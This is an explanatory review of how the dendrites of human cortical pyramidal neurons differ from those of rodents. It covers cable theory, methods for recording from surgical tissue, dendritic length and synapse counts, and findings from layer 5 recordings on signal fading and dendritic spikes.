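# Distinctive dendritic properties of human cortical neurons

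## Pyramidal neurons, dendritic signals and human tissue

Dendrites are the branches on which a neuron receives signals from other neurons. The most common type of neuron in the cerebral cortex is the pyramidal neuron, an excitatory cell with a large dendritic tree. Physiologists have spent decades working out how that tree combines thousands of inputs into one output, mostly by studying rats and mice. Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons* that knowledge of electrically active dendrites came "almost entirely" from rodents. Most detailed computer models of single neurons are also based on rodents, which raises the question of whether they describe human neurons.

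Human dendrites might work differently from rodent dendrites, if only because human cortical neurons are bigger, and the size of a dendrite affects how voltage travels along it. Fişek and Häusser (2020), in *Are Human Dendrites Different?*, add that the brain contains so many dendrites that even small differences in how each one works could add up to a large effect. Such differences could also affect estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain, which depend on assumptions about how much a single neuron does.

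The simplest model of a neuron is the point neuron, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through one fixed curve. Hu, Glatz and Palmer (2026) point out in *Local processors* that nearly all artificial neural networks consist of such units. A point neuron has no shape, but in a real neuron the effect of an input depends partly on its position on the dendritic tree.

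### The parts of the cell

The soma, or cell body, of a pyramidal neuron is shaped roughly like a rounded pyramid. A single thick apical dendrite rises from its top toward the pia, the thin membrane that covers the brain. Thinner oblique dendrites branch off this trunk at various angles. The trunk forks higher up and ends in fine branches called the tuft. Several shorter basal dendrites spread out from the bottom of the soma, and the axon, the cell's one output fiber, usually starts there too.

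The dendrites have thousands of tiny protrusions called spines, where most excitatory synapses are located. At these synapses, another neuron's axon releases glutamate, which opens receptor channels in the spine and lets positive current into the cell. Inhibitory synapses, which release the transmitter GABA, oppose this excitation. They contact the soma and axon as well as the dendrites.

Anatomists divide the cortex into six layers, numbered from the surface down. Layer 1 has no pyramidal cell bodies, though the tufts of many deeper cells end in it. Pyramidal neurons of layers 2 and 3, which physiologists usually treat together as layer 2/3, have somas fairly close to the surface, so they need only a moderately long apical dendrite. A layer 5 neuron with a tuft in layer 1 needs one that spans most of the cortex. In *Enhanced Dendritic Compartmentalization in Human Cortical Neurons*, Beaulieu-Laroche,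 Toloza and colleagues (2018) recorded from layer 5 somas 1.5 to 2.2 millimeters below the pia in human temporal cortex, compared with 0.65 to 0.95 millimeters for their rat cells.

The basal dendrites mainly receive feedforward input, such as incoming sensory signals, while the apical tuft mainly receives feedback from other cortical areas and from deeper brain structures. How well a voltage travels from the tuft to the soma therefore affects how strongly feedback can influence the neuron's output.

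### How a synaptic signal spreads and fades

Current entering at one synapse slightly raises the voltage across the nearby membrane for a few milliseconds to tens of milliseconds. This is an excitatory postsynaptic potential, or EPSP. One EPSP is usually far too small to make the cell fire, so many have to add up where the action potential starts. In most neurons this is the first stretch of the axon, where sodium channels are dense. For this reason, Spruston, Stuart and Häusser (2016), in *Principles of Dendritic Integration*, by default measure an input by its effect at the soma, from which the axon usually emerges.

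On the way, some of the current leaks out through the membrane. Wilfrid Rall described this loss mathematically by treating the dendrite as a leaky electrical cable. Take a long cylinder of uniform diameter whose channels do not respond to voltage (a "passive" cable), and hold one point at a steady voltage V₀ above rest. At a distance x the voltage is then

V(x) = V₀ e^(−x/λ)

where λ, the length constant, is the distance over which the voltage falls to about 37% of its starting value:

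λ = √( (d/4) × (Rm/Ri) )

Here d is the diameter of the dendrite. Rm is the specific membrane resistance, in ohm·cm²: the higher it is, the less current escapes through a given area of membrane. Ri is the resistivity of the fluid inside the cell, in ohm·cm, and a high value hinders current from flowing along the dendrite. (Some papers write Ra for Ri.)

The formula follows from comparing two resistances. A cylinder one centimeter long has a membrane area of πd, so its resistance to current leaking out is Rm/(πd). Its cross-section is πd²/4, so its resistance to current flowing along the inside is 4Ri/(πd²). The length constant is the square root of the ratio of the first resistance to the second. A thicker dendrite leaks more because it has more membrane, but its internal resistance falls faster than its membrane resistance, so the signal reaches farther.

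*Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) uses Rm = 15,000 ohm·cm² and Ri = 150 ohm·cm in one of its calculations. With these values and a dendrite 2 micrometers (µm), or 0.0002 cm, thick, d/4 is 0.00005 cm and Rm/Ri is 100 cm. Their product is 0.005 cm², and its square root is 0.0707 cm, or about 707 µm. A steady 10 millivolts at one point would shrink to 3.7 millivolts after 707 µm and to about 1.4 millivolts after twice that distance. Because of the square root, a dendrite has to be four times as thick to carry a signal twice as far.

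Real dendrites depart from this ideal in several ways. They taper, branch and come to an end. The large membrane area of the soma and its other dendrites also draws off current, so voltage can fade by different amounts in the two directions along the same stretch of dendrite. And synaptic signals are brief. Before the voltage can change, current has to charge the membrane, which stores charge like a capacitor, and this blunts fast signals more than slow ones. The relevant quantity is the specific membrane capacitance, Cm, for which textbooks give about 1 microfarad per square centimeter. Multiplied by Rm it gives the membrane time constant τ, 15 milliseconds in the example. For a voltage that oscillates f times per second, cable theory replaces λ by

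λ(f) = λ √( 2 / (1 + √(1 + (2πfτ)²)) )

At 100 cycles per second, the length constant in the example falls from 707 µm to about 310 µm. If Cm were half as large, it would fall only to about 415 µm, so the disputed capacitance of human membranes affects estimates of how far fast signals travel.

The same synaptic input also produces a larger local voltage on a thin, remote branch than at the soma, because the branch has little membrane to charge and few paths through which current can leave. In a simulated pyramidal neuron, Spruston and colleagues moved a synapse from the soma far out onto a dendrite. The local EPSP grew, but it shrank nearly tenfold on its way to the soma, where it was about a third the size of the EPSP produced when the synapse was at the soma. With a membrane ten times leakier, the EPSP shrank nearly a hundredfold along the way.

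A large local voltage that hardly reaches the soma looks like a waste in a purely passive cell. Dendrites, however, contain voltage-dependent channels.

### Spikes that start in dendrites

An action potential is a chain reaction in which a rise in voltage opens channels, and the current through them raises the voltage further, opening more channels. Dendrites can start their own chain reactions, called dendritic spikes. Physiologists distinguish three main kinds by the channel that carries the current. The figures below come from the review by Hu and colleagues and are based largely on rodent work.

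Sodium spikes rise and decay within milliseconds. They are usually small and stay near where they began, and they can occur in most parts of the dendritic tree. A sodium spike may lift a local signal above the background without setting off an action potential at the soma.

Calcium spikes arise in the apical dendrite and last tens to hundreds of milliseconds. They can spread widely, and one that reaches the soma of a rodent layer 5 neuron can turn a single action potential into a rapid burst.

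NMDA spikes depend on the NMDA receptor, a glutamate receptor that passes current only when glutamate is bound and the surrounding membrane is already depolarized, because at rest a magnesium ion blocks its channel. One active synapse rarely provides enough depolarization, but several neighboring synapses active at about the same time can, triggering a local spike that lasts some 50 to 100 milliseconds and spreads only about 30 µm along the branch. The branch therefore responds to coincident input. In *Synaptic integration in tuft dendrites of layer 5 pyramidal neurons*, Larkum, Nevian and colleagues (2009) proposed a general scheme for the rodent cell. All the fine branches, both basal and tuft, combine their inputs through NMDA receptors, while a calcium zone in the apical dendrite and a sodium zone at the soma and axon collect the results.

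After the axon fires, a backpropagating action potential also travels from the soma into the dendrites, generally losing amplitude as it goes. If it coincides with synaptic input to the distal apical dendrite, the two together can trigger a calcium spike that neither would trigger alone, and the cell may fire a burst of action potentials. Feedforward input to the basal dendrites and feedback input to the apical tuft can interact in this way.

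A dendritic subunit is a stretch of dendrite that produces its own spikes, largely independently of the rest of the cell. A neuron with many subunits resembles a small network more than a point neuron. The number of subunits depends on compartmentalization, the degree to which voltage changes in one part of the cell fail to reach others. When signals fade strongly, each branch can work undisturbed by its neighbors, but it is harder for the result to affect the cell's output. Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues stress that compartmentalization depends on membrane properties and voltage-dependent channels, which anatomy alone does not reveal. These properties have to be measured in living human neurons.

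### Where the human tissue comes from

The human tissue for these studies comes from neurosurgery. To treat drug-resistant epilepsy or remove a tumor, surgeons often have to cut out cortex that lies in the way of the diseased structures. This access tissue comes mostly from the temporal lobe. In *Unique membrane properties and enhanced signal processing in human neocortical neurons*, Eyal, Verhoog and colleagues (2016) used only cortex that looked normal on MRI and lay outside the epileptic focus or tumor. Neuropathologists at Massachusetts General Hospital, which supplied Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues, examined the tissue before releasing it for research. These checks cannot rule out every effect of a patient's illness or medication, and there is no cortex from healthy volunteers for comparison.

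Tissue needs to be processed quickly after it is removed. In Amsterdam, Eyal and colleagues placed it in ice-cold artificial cerebrospinal fluid within 30 seconds and began slicing within 15 minutes, in a laboratory 500 meters from the operating room. Transport took 20 to 35 minutes for the Boston samples. Laboratories commonly use a cutting solution with sucrose or choline in place of most of the sodium, to prevent firing from exhausting the neurons. A vibrating blade then cuts slices 300 to 400 µm thick, which recover in warm fluid for about half an hour. The slices can remain usable for a day or more, and the Boston group recorded from them up to 34 hours after slicing.

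How much of a neuron survives slicing depends on the direction of the cut. Rich and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Reveals Human–Rodent Differences in H-Current Kinetics*, cut at right angles to the cortical surface, as most groups do, so that apical dendrites lie within the slice and lose as little as possible. Still, human layer 5 apical dendrites can be two millimeters long, and according to *Diversity amongst human cortical pyramidal neurons revealed via their sag currents* (2021), truncating them is common and unavoidable. Basal and oblique branches that extend out of the plane of the slice also lose their ends.

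Tore, Monni and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, regard fresh slices as a faithful model because the slices preserve the arrangement of the cells, their gene expression and much of their activity. But a slice has lost its connections to the rest of the brain, and with them the constant input that a neuron receives in an awake person.

### Recording and simulation

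In patch-clamp recording, the experimenter presses a fine glass pipette against a cell until the membrane seals to the glass, then breaks the patch of membrane under the tip. This connects the pipette to the inside of the cell, so it can both inject current and measure voltage. With one pipette on the soma and another on the apical dendrite, the experimenter can inject current at either site and measure how much of the voltage change reaches the other. If a spike appears at the dendritic pipette first, it probably began in the dendrite. Drugs help to identify the channels involved. For example, a spike that disappears under tetrodotoxin, which blocks most sodium channels, needed sodium channels at some stage.

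To find a dendrite a few micrometers thick inside a slab of tissue, Oláh, Lákovics and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated signal propagation speed in human neocortical dendrites*, let a fluorescent dye spread from the somatic pipette for at least ten minutes. They then steered the second pipette to the glowing dendrite under a two-photon microscope, which uses pulses of infrared light to image deep tissue. The pipette for a dendrite has to be narrow, which makes the recording less accurate. In the layer 2/3 recordings by Gidon and colleagues, the electrical resistance between pipette and cell was 40 to 200 megaohms at the dendrite, against 12 to 20 at the soma, and they had to correct the measured voltages for it. Nobody can patch the thinnest and most remote branches, according to Spruston and colleagues, so paired recordings probably miss the most severe fading.

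Two-photon imaging can reach some of those branches. The experimenter fills the cell with a dye that brightens when it binds calcium, triggers action potentials at the soma and scans one branch after another to see where calcium enters. This produces a map of a single cell that two electrodes could not provide. The map is indirect because the dye detects calcium instead of voltage, and its signal changes more slowly than a sodium spike.

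Neither method can deliver a chosen pattern of input to hundreds of synapses across the dendritic tree, so researchers use simulations. They fill the recorded cell with a stain, trace its branches in three dimensions and divide the tracing into short compartments. A program treats each compartment as a small electrical circuit coupled to its neighbors. Gidon and colleagues' model has 101 sections of basal dendrite and 81 of apical dendrite, divided into compartments no longer than 30 µm.

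To estimate Rm, Ri and Cm, Eyal and colleagues injected 2-millisecond pulses of current into the soma of a living cell, averaged 50 responses, and adjusted the three values in a model of the same cell until the simulated voltage matched the recorded one. They then tested the fitted model on pulses they had not used for the fit. Spines are too numerous to trace one by one, so modelers usually account for them with a factor F, the area of dendrite and spines together divided by the area of the dendrite alone. They multiply Cm by F and divide Rm by F, as if the spine membrane lay flat on the branch. Eyal and colleagues set F to 1.9 and modeled in full only the spines that received a simulated synapse.

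Researchers can use a model of this kind to study questions that experiments on slices can't answer, such as how many NMDA spikes one neuron could sustain at the same time. The results depend on the channels and synapses that the modelers put in, and for human neurons they have had to guess many of these or borrow them from rodents. A simulation also can't show whether a human brain ever sends a neuron the pattern of input that it assumes. That would require recordings from dendrites in a living person's brain, which nobody had made when Fişek and Häusser wrote in 2020.

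## Anatomical measurements of size, branching and synapse number

Human pyramidal neurons in layers 2 and 3 have two to three times the total dendritic length of those in mice. The exact ratio depends on which cells researchers compare and how much of each cell survives slicing. Based on electron microscopy, the number of synapses per neuron appears to increase much less than dendritic length.

### How researchers trace a dendritic tree

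Most of the measurements come from neurons that researchers have also recorded from. During the recording, a tracer molecule called biocytin diffuses from the pipette into the neuron. The researchers then fix the slice in formaldehyde and add chemicals that darken the biocytin, so that the cell stands out against unstained tissue and they can trace its branches under a microscope. *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence* (Goriounova, Heyer and colleagues, 2018) used 72 human cells traced in this way and excluded any with major truncations.

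Even the cells that pass such a check are rarely whole. Kanari, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Of mice and men* that human layer 2/3 dendrites reach an average of 692 µm from the soma, compared with 349 µm in the mouse. Many of their cells came from slices 350 µm thick, where even a neuron in the middle has only 175 µm of tissue on either side. Slicing probably removes more dendrite from human cells than from mouse cells, so the measured human-to-mouse ratio may be too low.

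The staining method also affects measurements. Cells in Goriounova and colleagues' sample, from layers 2 to 4 of the temporal cortex, had an average of 14.67 ± 4 mm of dendrite, almost twice as much as earlier post-mortem studies had reported. Many of those studies used the Golgi method, which stains scattered cells in dead tissue. Goriounova and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the thinness of the post-mortem sections, which were 120 to 250 µm thick, and partly to some earlier studies having measured only basal dendrites.

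### Length, branching and thickness

*Dendritic and axonal architecture of individual pyramidal neurons* (Mohan, Verhoog and colleagues, 2015) compared traced cells from the temporal cortex of humans, macaques and mice. Human layer 2 and layer 3 neurons had three times the dendritic length of macaque or mouse neurons. The macaque comparison suggests that dendrites this long are not a general feature of primates.

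Kanari and colleagues later assembled a larger set from several laboratories, with 235 human and 38 mouse cells from layers 2 and 3 of the temporal association cortex. They found a ratio closer to two. The table gives their means and standard deviations, with ratios calculated from the means.

| Layer 2/3 pyramidal neurons | Human | Mouse | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total dendritic length | 11.6 ± 5.5 mm | 5.5 ± 2.2 mm | 2.1 |
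| Apical length | 6.0 ± 2.6 mm | 2.5 ± 1.0 mm | 2.4 |
| Basal length | 5.6 ± 3.9 mm | 3.0 ± 1.5 mm | 1.9 |
| Apical branches | 54 ± 21 | 36 ± 11 | 1.5 |
| Basal branches | 61 ± 34 | 46 ± 19 | 1.3 |
| Reach from the soma | 692 ± 272 µm | 349 ± 96 µm | 2.0 |

Differences in how laboratories select cells may explain part of the gap between the "threefold" and "twofold" estimates. A laboratory that accepts only nearly complete cells will report longer dendrites. So will one that samples deeper cells, because dendritic length increases with distance from the pia. Human layer 2/3 neurons also vary widely. Some have a sparse apical tuft and others a profuse one, and the standard deviation of total length in Kanari and colleagues' human sample is almost half the mean.

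Neuron anatomy also varies between cortical regions. *Key morphological features of human pyramidal neurons* (2024) describes more than 200 human cells injected with a fluorescent dye. Cells from the temporal association cortex were larger, had more complex branching and had more spines than cells from the primary visual cortex. Surgeons mostly remove temporal cortex, so the usual figures for human neurons come from a region where the cells are particularly large.

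The extra length comes from longer branches as well as from more of them. Total length divided by the number of branches is about 100 µm in the human cells and 67 µm in the mouse cells. Mohan and colleagues also found longer segments in human neurons. The unbranched end pieces of the basal dendrites are especially long.

Kanari and colleagues found that human dendrites were almost twice as thick as mouse dendrites close to the soma, but that average thickness was similar in the two species beyond about 150 µm along the branch. A cable model that thickened every branch would therefore be wrong for most of the tree, and would underestimate how much signals from remote branches fade.

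### Why a human tree is not an enlarged mouse tree

Mohan and colleagues tested a version of the idea that human neurons are scaled-up mouse neurons, which would let modelers produce a human cell by enlarging a mouse one. They used an algorithm to cluster cells by shape, without species labels, and 88% of the human layer 2 and layer 3 neurons fell into clusters separate from the mouse and macaque cells.

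Kanari and colleagues tested the idea more directly by reducing each tree to a "barcode". Every branch becomes a bar that starts at the distance from the soma where the branch forks off and stops at the distance where it ends. If a tree grows by a factor α without changing its shape, both ends of every bar move outward by the same factor:

(b, t) → (αb, αt)

where b is the distance of the fork and t the distance of the tip. The researchers had a computer search for the α that brought the mouse barcodes as close as possible to the human ones. They then allowed more freedom, with one factor for the forks and another for the tips, which lets branches lengthen more than the spaces between them. Neither version fitted the human data adequately.

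The stretched mouse cells lacked a dense set of long branches fairly close to the soma, relative to the size of a large human cell. The difference between the species was greatest 200 to 500 µm from the soma. Kanari and colleagues saw the same pattern in layer 5 of the temporal cortex and in the hippocampus, a structure beneath it. The layer 5 comparison included 69 human neurons but only eight from mice, so it is much weaker than the comparison for layers 2 and 3.

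To put a number on the complexity of a tree, they used the entropy of its barcode:

E = −Σ (lᵢ/L) log(lᵢ/L)

Here lᵢ is the length of bar i and L is the sum of all the lengths. Entropy is high when a tree has many branches of similar length and low when a few branches account for most of the length. Scaling the whole tree doesn't change its entropy, because every lᵢ and L grow by the same factor. The measure therefore separates complexity from size. It describes only the tree's shape, not what the neuron does with its inputs.

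### What the branching could mean for networks

Human neurons lie farther apart than mouse neurons. Kanari and colleagues use densities of about 25,700 neurons per cubic millimeter in the human temporal cortex and 137,600 in the mouse, and calculate that the nearest pyramidal neuron is 21 µm away in the human cortex and 11.5 µm in the mouse. They asked whether the shape of human dendrites makes up for the greater distance.

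They modeled layers 2 and 3 of each species on a computer as a column. The columns had the same width, but the human one was 1,070 µm high and the mouse one 235 µm, to match the real thickness of the layers. They filled the columns with copies of traced neurons, repairing branches lost in slicing, and marked every place where an axon came within 2 µm of a dendrite as a potential synapse. They then deleted connections at random until about 4% of all possible connections between neurons remained.

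The researchers compared the networks by counting directed simplices, which are groups of neurons in which every pair is connected and the connections all point in a consistent direction, from one source neuron to one final receiver. The human pyramidal network contained about three times as many simplices as the mouse network. Its largest groups had 13 neurons, compared with 10 in the mouse, even though the average human pyramidal neuron received connections from fewer pyramidal neurons in the model (538 versus 712).

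A hybrid network helped isolate the cause by combining human cell densities, layer thickness and axons with mouse dendrites stretched to human length. The number of simplices among its pyramidal neurons fell to about the mouse level. Stretching a mouse dendrite widens the gaps between its branches, so a passing axon can more easily miss them, whereas the dense branching of human cells fills these gaps.

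The hybrid is good evidence that dendritic shape matters within the model, but the model's wiring rule is crude. It selects connections at random among nearby neurons, which real neurons do not do, and Kanari and colleagues warn against comparing their connection counts directly with those of real circuits. They also had to copy about 500 traced cells to produce some 10,000, and most human axons were incomplete. Missing axons would make the model's count of human simplices too low, while the other simplifications could bias the result in either direction.

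The same paper also estimates how much information a single neuron could store in the arrangement of its synapses. If the neuron just adds up its inputs, only the number of synapses from each input matters. If each branch combines its inputs nonlinearly before passing on a result, it also matters which inputs share a branch. For d different inputs and m branches with k synapses each (s = mk in total), the two capacities in bits are

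linear: 2 log₂ C(s + d − 1, s)

nonlinear: 2 log₂ C( C(k + d − 1, k) + m − 1, m )

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to pick r items out of n. Take two inputs, A and B, and two branches with two synapses each. A neuron that only adds can distinguish five arrangements, with zero to four synapses from A. With nonlinear branches there are six, because two synapses from each input can either share branches (AB and AB) or keep to separate ones (AA and BB). The capacity rises from 4.6 to 5.2 bits, and the gap widens quickly in larger trees.

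Kanari and colleagues found that this capacity rises with the complexity of the tree, which nearly follows from the formula because both quantities grow with the number of branches. They also note that m is the number of computational subunits, which may differ from the number of physical branches, so a human neuron with 40% more branches than a mouse neuron does not necessarily have 40% more subunits.

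### Synapses per neuron

Researchers have often assumed that larger dendritic trees receive correspondingly more synapses. Eyal and colleagues gave a range of 15,000 to 30,000 synapses for a human layer 2/3 pyramidal neuron. *Genes, Cells and Brain Areas of Intelligence*, a 2019 review, described human dendrites as three times the size of rodent dendrites, with twice as many synapses.

With electron microscopy, researchers can identify synapses directly in a small block of tissue and trace which neurons they belong to. Loomba and colleagues (2022), in *Connectomic comparison of mouse and human cortex*, did this for five blocks of mouse cortex, two of macaque and two of human, with about 1.6 million synapses in all. They used human tissue from tumor operations rather than epilepsy operations because years of epilepsy medication might have altered the synapses. They estimated that a human pyramidal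 neuron receives about 15,000 synaptic inputs, 25% more than the 12,000 or so a mouse neuron receives, although human cortex is about three times as thick.

Human dendrites are longer but carry few extra synapses because the synapses are farther apart. Kanari and colleagues cite densities of 2.15 synapses per micrometer of dendrite in the mouse and 0.88 in humans. Multiplying these by their own average dendritic lengths gives about 11,800 synapses for the mouse neuron and 10,200 for the human one. The longer human dendrites that Goriounova and colleagues measured would give 12,900. To reach 15,000 at this density, a neuron would need about 17 mm of dendrite, which is plausible for a large cell or for one that slicing has not shortened. A human neuron's estimated synapse count therefore ranges from slightly below a mouse neuron's to a quarter above it, depending on the dendritic length used.

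Synapse spacing may matter for NMDA spikes. In rodents, each spike spreads over roughly 30 µm of dendrite, a length that would hold about 65 synapses in the mouse and 26 in the human.

Whether counts per volume of tissue agree with the electron microscopy depends on the synapse density used for humans. Kanari and colleagues use published densities of 1.18 billion synapses per cubic millimeter in humans and 2.66 billion in mice. Dividing these by the number of neurons in the same volume gives 46,000 synapses per human neuron and 19,000 per mouse neuron, a ratio of 2.4. But the human density may be much too high. *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics*, a 2025 study of the human entorhinal cortex, cites 490 million synapses per cubic millimeter for layer 3 of a temporal area. With that density, the human count drops to 19,000 per neuron, about the same as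 for the mouse. This match is only approximate, because the counts are averages over all neurons and newer methods might also change the mouse figure.

The choice of synapse density also affects the estimated length of dendrite in a given volume of cortex. Kanari and colleagues divided synapses per volume by synapses per micrometer of dendrite and concluded that a cubic millimeter of cortex contains a similar length of dendrite in both species, about 1,340 meters in humans and 1,240 in mice. With the lower human synapse density, the human figure would be only about 560 meters. Adding up the dendrites of 25,700 neurons, at 11.6 mm each, gives only about 300 meters. Dendrites that pass through from deeper layers and branches lost in slicing would account for some of the shortfall, but a gap of more than fourfold is hard to explain without an error in at least one of the densities.

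The evidence on spacing is mixed. Researchers using light microscopes have often counted more spines per micrometer on dendrites from the human temporal cortex than on those from mice. Small spines are easy to miss with this method, and mouse spines tend to be smaller, which might explain the conflict. Light microscopists also tend to sample particular stretches of dendrite, and spine density varies along the tree and between regions.

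Evidence from another primate makes proportional scaling look even less likely. UChicago Medicine's *Contrary to expectations, study finds primate neurons have fewer synapses than mice* describes work by Gregg Wildenberg and colleagues, who found fewer synapses per neuron in the visual cortex of macaques than in that of mice. This result can't be applied directly to the human temporal cortex, where pyramidal neurons are larger and have more spines than in the visual cortex, but it shows that neurons in a bigger brain can each receive fewer inputs.

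### Dendritic size and IQ

Goriounova and colleagues also tested whether people with larger dendritic trees score higher on intelligence tests. Their patients took a standard IQ test, usually within a week before surgery, and the researchers measured the neurons without knowing the scores. In the 25 patients whose neurons they had traced, average dendritic length correlated with IQ at r = 0.51, so it statistically accounted for about 26% of the variation in IQ. The correlation between IQ and the number of branch points was slightly weaker, at 0.46.

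The correlation of 0.51 is large for a single biological measure, but the sample was only 25 people, so a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.75. Half the patients contributed only one or two neurons each, so the average for any one person was uncertain.

The researchers suggest that large dendrites help a neuron respond to fast changes in its input. A larger dendritic tree draws current away from the axon more quickly as an action potential begins, which makes the voltage rise more steeply. In a simulation, they gave all 72 traced cells the same channels so that only their shapes differed. The larger cells could time their action potentials to input that changed up to 400 or 500 times per second, while smaller ones began to fail at around 200.

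Recordings from 129 neurons in 31 patients gave some support to the idea. As neurons fired repeatedly, their action potentials rose more slowly. The speed of the rise fell on average to 84% of its initial value in patients with an IQ above 100, compared with 74% in patients below 100. Among 21 neurons that were measured for size as well as recorded, the action potentials of larger neurons slowed less.

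This correlation cannot show that large dendrites cause high IQ. Severe epilepsy and some epilepsy drugs can impair thinking, and they might also affect neurons. Goriounova and colleagues found no correlation between their measurements and age at epilepsy onset, duration of epilepsy or seizure frequency, and Mohan and colleagues found no link between dendritic shape and disease. However, in *Clinical parameters affect the structure and function of superficial pyramidal neurons*, Lenz, Kruse and colleagues (2024) reported that clinical factors do affect neurons.

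Even a causal link between dendritic size and IQ would not prove that each neuron performs more computation. Patients with longer dendrites also tended to have a thicker temporal cortex, and thickness correlated with IQ too. Larger neurons could contribute to intelligence through the timing of their output or the connections they make, even if their dendrites combined inputs the same way as those of smaller neurons.

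## Recordings from layer 5 dendrites and the isolation of distant inputs

In 2018, Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues made patch-clamp recordings from the apical dendrites of human and rat layer 5 neurons to test whether the greater length of human dendrites weakens distant inputs. They found that voltage fades over about the same distance in both species. Because human apical dendrites are much longer, a smaller share of a distant signal reaches the soma.

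### The cells and the measurements

The human neurons came from the anterior temporal lobes of epilepsy patients aged 20 to 42, and the rat neurons from the temporal association cortex of adult males. In both species, the researchers looked for the largest layer 5 somas and the thickest apical dendrites to compare similar cells. They recorded from human dendrites up to 1,834 µm from the soma.

The table lists the main experiments. "Half-distance" is the distance over which a voltage falls by half, and "distal" means more than 400 µm from the soma in rats and more than 900 µm in humans.

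| Measurement | Rat recordings (animals) | Human recordings (patients) | Rat result | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing at the soma | 70 (18) | 39 (6) | Mostly bursts | Few bursts |
| Half-distance toward the soma, steady voltage | 17 (9) | 16 (4) | 453 µm | 456 µm |
| Half-distance away from the soma, steady voltage | 19 (10) | 15 (3) | 277 µm | 533 µm |
| Half-distance toward the soma, brief signal | 13 (8) | 11 (2) | 408 µm | 417 µm |
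| Half-distance away from the soma, brief signal | 14 (9) | 10 (2) | 474 µm | 683 µm |
| Distal input resistance (median) | 72 (19) | 26 (7) | 15.7 MΩ | 35.1 MΩ |
| Distal dendritic spikes | 43 (17) | 19 (4) | Wide | Narrower, with less area |
| HCN channel current in distal membrane patches (median) | 56 (8) | 34 (2) | 13.1 pA | 4.6 pA |

Several of the human results depend on only two to four patients. The statistical tests treat every recording as independent, although neurons from one patient share that person's age, illness and medication. The tiny p-values in some tests therefore overstate how certain the results are for people in general. The researchers did check that transport, age and time since slicing could not explain the difference in input resistance.

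### How much of a distant voltage arrives

To measure how much a signal fades on its way to the soma, the researchers made paired recordings and injected a steady negative current, which lowers the voltage without triggering spikes. The voltage change halved over 453 µm in rats (95% confidence interval 406 to 531) and 456 µm in humans (384 to 536).

A rough calculation shows what this means for a distant input. If voltage fades exponentially and halves over a distance h, the fraction left after a distance x is

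fraction = (1/2)^(x/h)

In both rats and humans, an input 550 µm from the soma is about 1.2 half-distances away, so 43% of its voltage arrives. But the human apical dendrite is roughly 2.5 times as long as the rat's, so the equivalent position is about 1,400 µm from the soma. An input there is 3.1 half-distances away, and only about 12% of its voltage arrives. The confidence interval for the human half-distance gives a range of 8% to 16%.

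The researchers fitted an S-shaped logistic curve rather than an exponential. The two curves differ little near the half-distance but greatly far from the soma. A logistic curve that starts near 100% and passes through 50% at 456 µm falls to a few percent or less by 1,400 µm, so the exponential estimate of 12% may be too high.

Some of the human measurements were also made between two points on the dendrite, rather than between the dendrite and the soma. In one cell, the pipettes were 511 and 1,507 µm up the dendrite. The researchers plotted all the measurements by the distance between the pipettes, but a soma draws off current differently from a stretch of dendrite, so the signal loss can differ between pairs of pipettes the same distance apart.

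When the researchers injected brief currents shaped like synaptic currents, the half-distances toward the soma were slightly shorter, as cable theory predicts, at 408 µm in rats and 417 µm in humans. The two species again hardly differed, which fits the researchers' finding, which other groups dispute, that human and rat membranes have the same capacitance.

In the other direction, from soma to dendrite, voltage traveled farther in human neurons than in rat neurons. A steady voltage fell by half over 533 µm in humans and 277 µm in rats. By the same exponential formula, about 16% of a voltage at the human soma would reach a point 1,400 µm away, compared with 25% at 550 µm in the rat. Human neurons therefore lose more of a signal between their two ends in both directions, especially when it travels toward the soma.

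### Local voltage and its effect on the soma

The effect of a distant input also depends on the size of the voltage change it produces where it arrives. Input resistance is the voltage change at a site divided by the current injected there. The median was 15.7 megaohms (MΩ) in distal rat dendrites and 35.1 MΩ in distal human ones, so a current of 100 picoamperes (pA) would change the local voltage by about 1.6 millivolts in the rat and 3.5 millivolts in the human.

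The larger local voltage in the human dendrite partly offsets the fading. If 43% of the voltage arrives in the rat and 12% in the human, the same 100 pA changes the voltage at the soma by about 0.7 millivolts in the rat and 0.4 in the human. The human input is then 1.6 times weaker at the soma, although the fraction that arrives is 3.6 times smaller. If only 3% arrived, as a logistic curve might give, the change at the human soma would be about 0.1 millivolts, roughly six times smaller than in the rat. These figures are only rough estimates because they combine medians from different cells and ignore spikes.

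Transfer resistance is the voltage produced at one site by a unit of current at another. Shapira and colleagues describe it as one way to define dendritic compartments, because two sites with a low transfer resistance between them are electrically separate. By this measure, the human apical dendrite is more separate from the soma than the rat's, but the difference is smaller than the percentages of arriving voltage suggest.

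### Weaker dendritic spikes and fewer bursts

In a rat neuron, a dendritic spike can overcome the fading. Injecting enough current 536 µm from the soma of one rat cell set off a wide dendritic spike together with a burst of action potentials at the soma. Injecting current at a comparable place on a human neuron, 1,256 µm from the soma, also set off dendritic spikes, but these died out on the way to the soma.

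Distal spikes were narrower in human dendrites than in rat dendrites, and the area under the voltage curve was smaller. The smallest current that triggered a spike in a distal dendrite did not differ significantly between the species. Human dendrites can therefore still respond locally to strong input, but that response has less effect on the soma.

The researchers measured these spikes at or near threshold. In their example human cell, the strongest current was only 100 pA above the minimum. Much stronger input, or input to many branches at once, might produce spikes that do reach the soma.

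When the researchers injected current at the soma, human neurons also needed more of it to fire than rat neurons did. At rheobase, most rat neurons fired bursts at more than 150 action potentials per second, while few human neurons did. The later action potentials in a rat burst were smaller and rose more slowly than the first, a sign that the dendrite was keeping the soma depolarized. The researchers did not see this pattern in human neurons.

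### Decoupling the two ends of a rat neuron

Human dendrites might produce weak spikes because their channels have different properties, or because the soma and the distal dendrite are too far apart to reinforce each other. To test which explanation was right, Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues weakened the link between these two regions in rat neurons and checked whether the cells then behaved like human ones.

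The researchers used voltage clamp, in which an amplifier supplies the current needed to hold the voltage constant at the pipette. Clamping the soma stopped it from firing. The clamp's control fades with distance, as any signal does, so the distal dendrite could still produce spikes. In six recordings from five rats, those spikes became much narrower, and their width, area and speed of rise no longer differed significantly from those of human dendritic spikes.

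The researchers then reversed the experiment, clamping the dendrite an average of 378 µm from the soma and injecting current at the soma. In eight recordings from five rats, the neurons still fired action potentials but no longer fired bursts.
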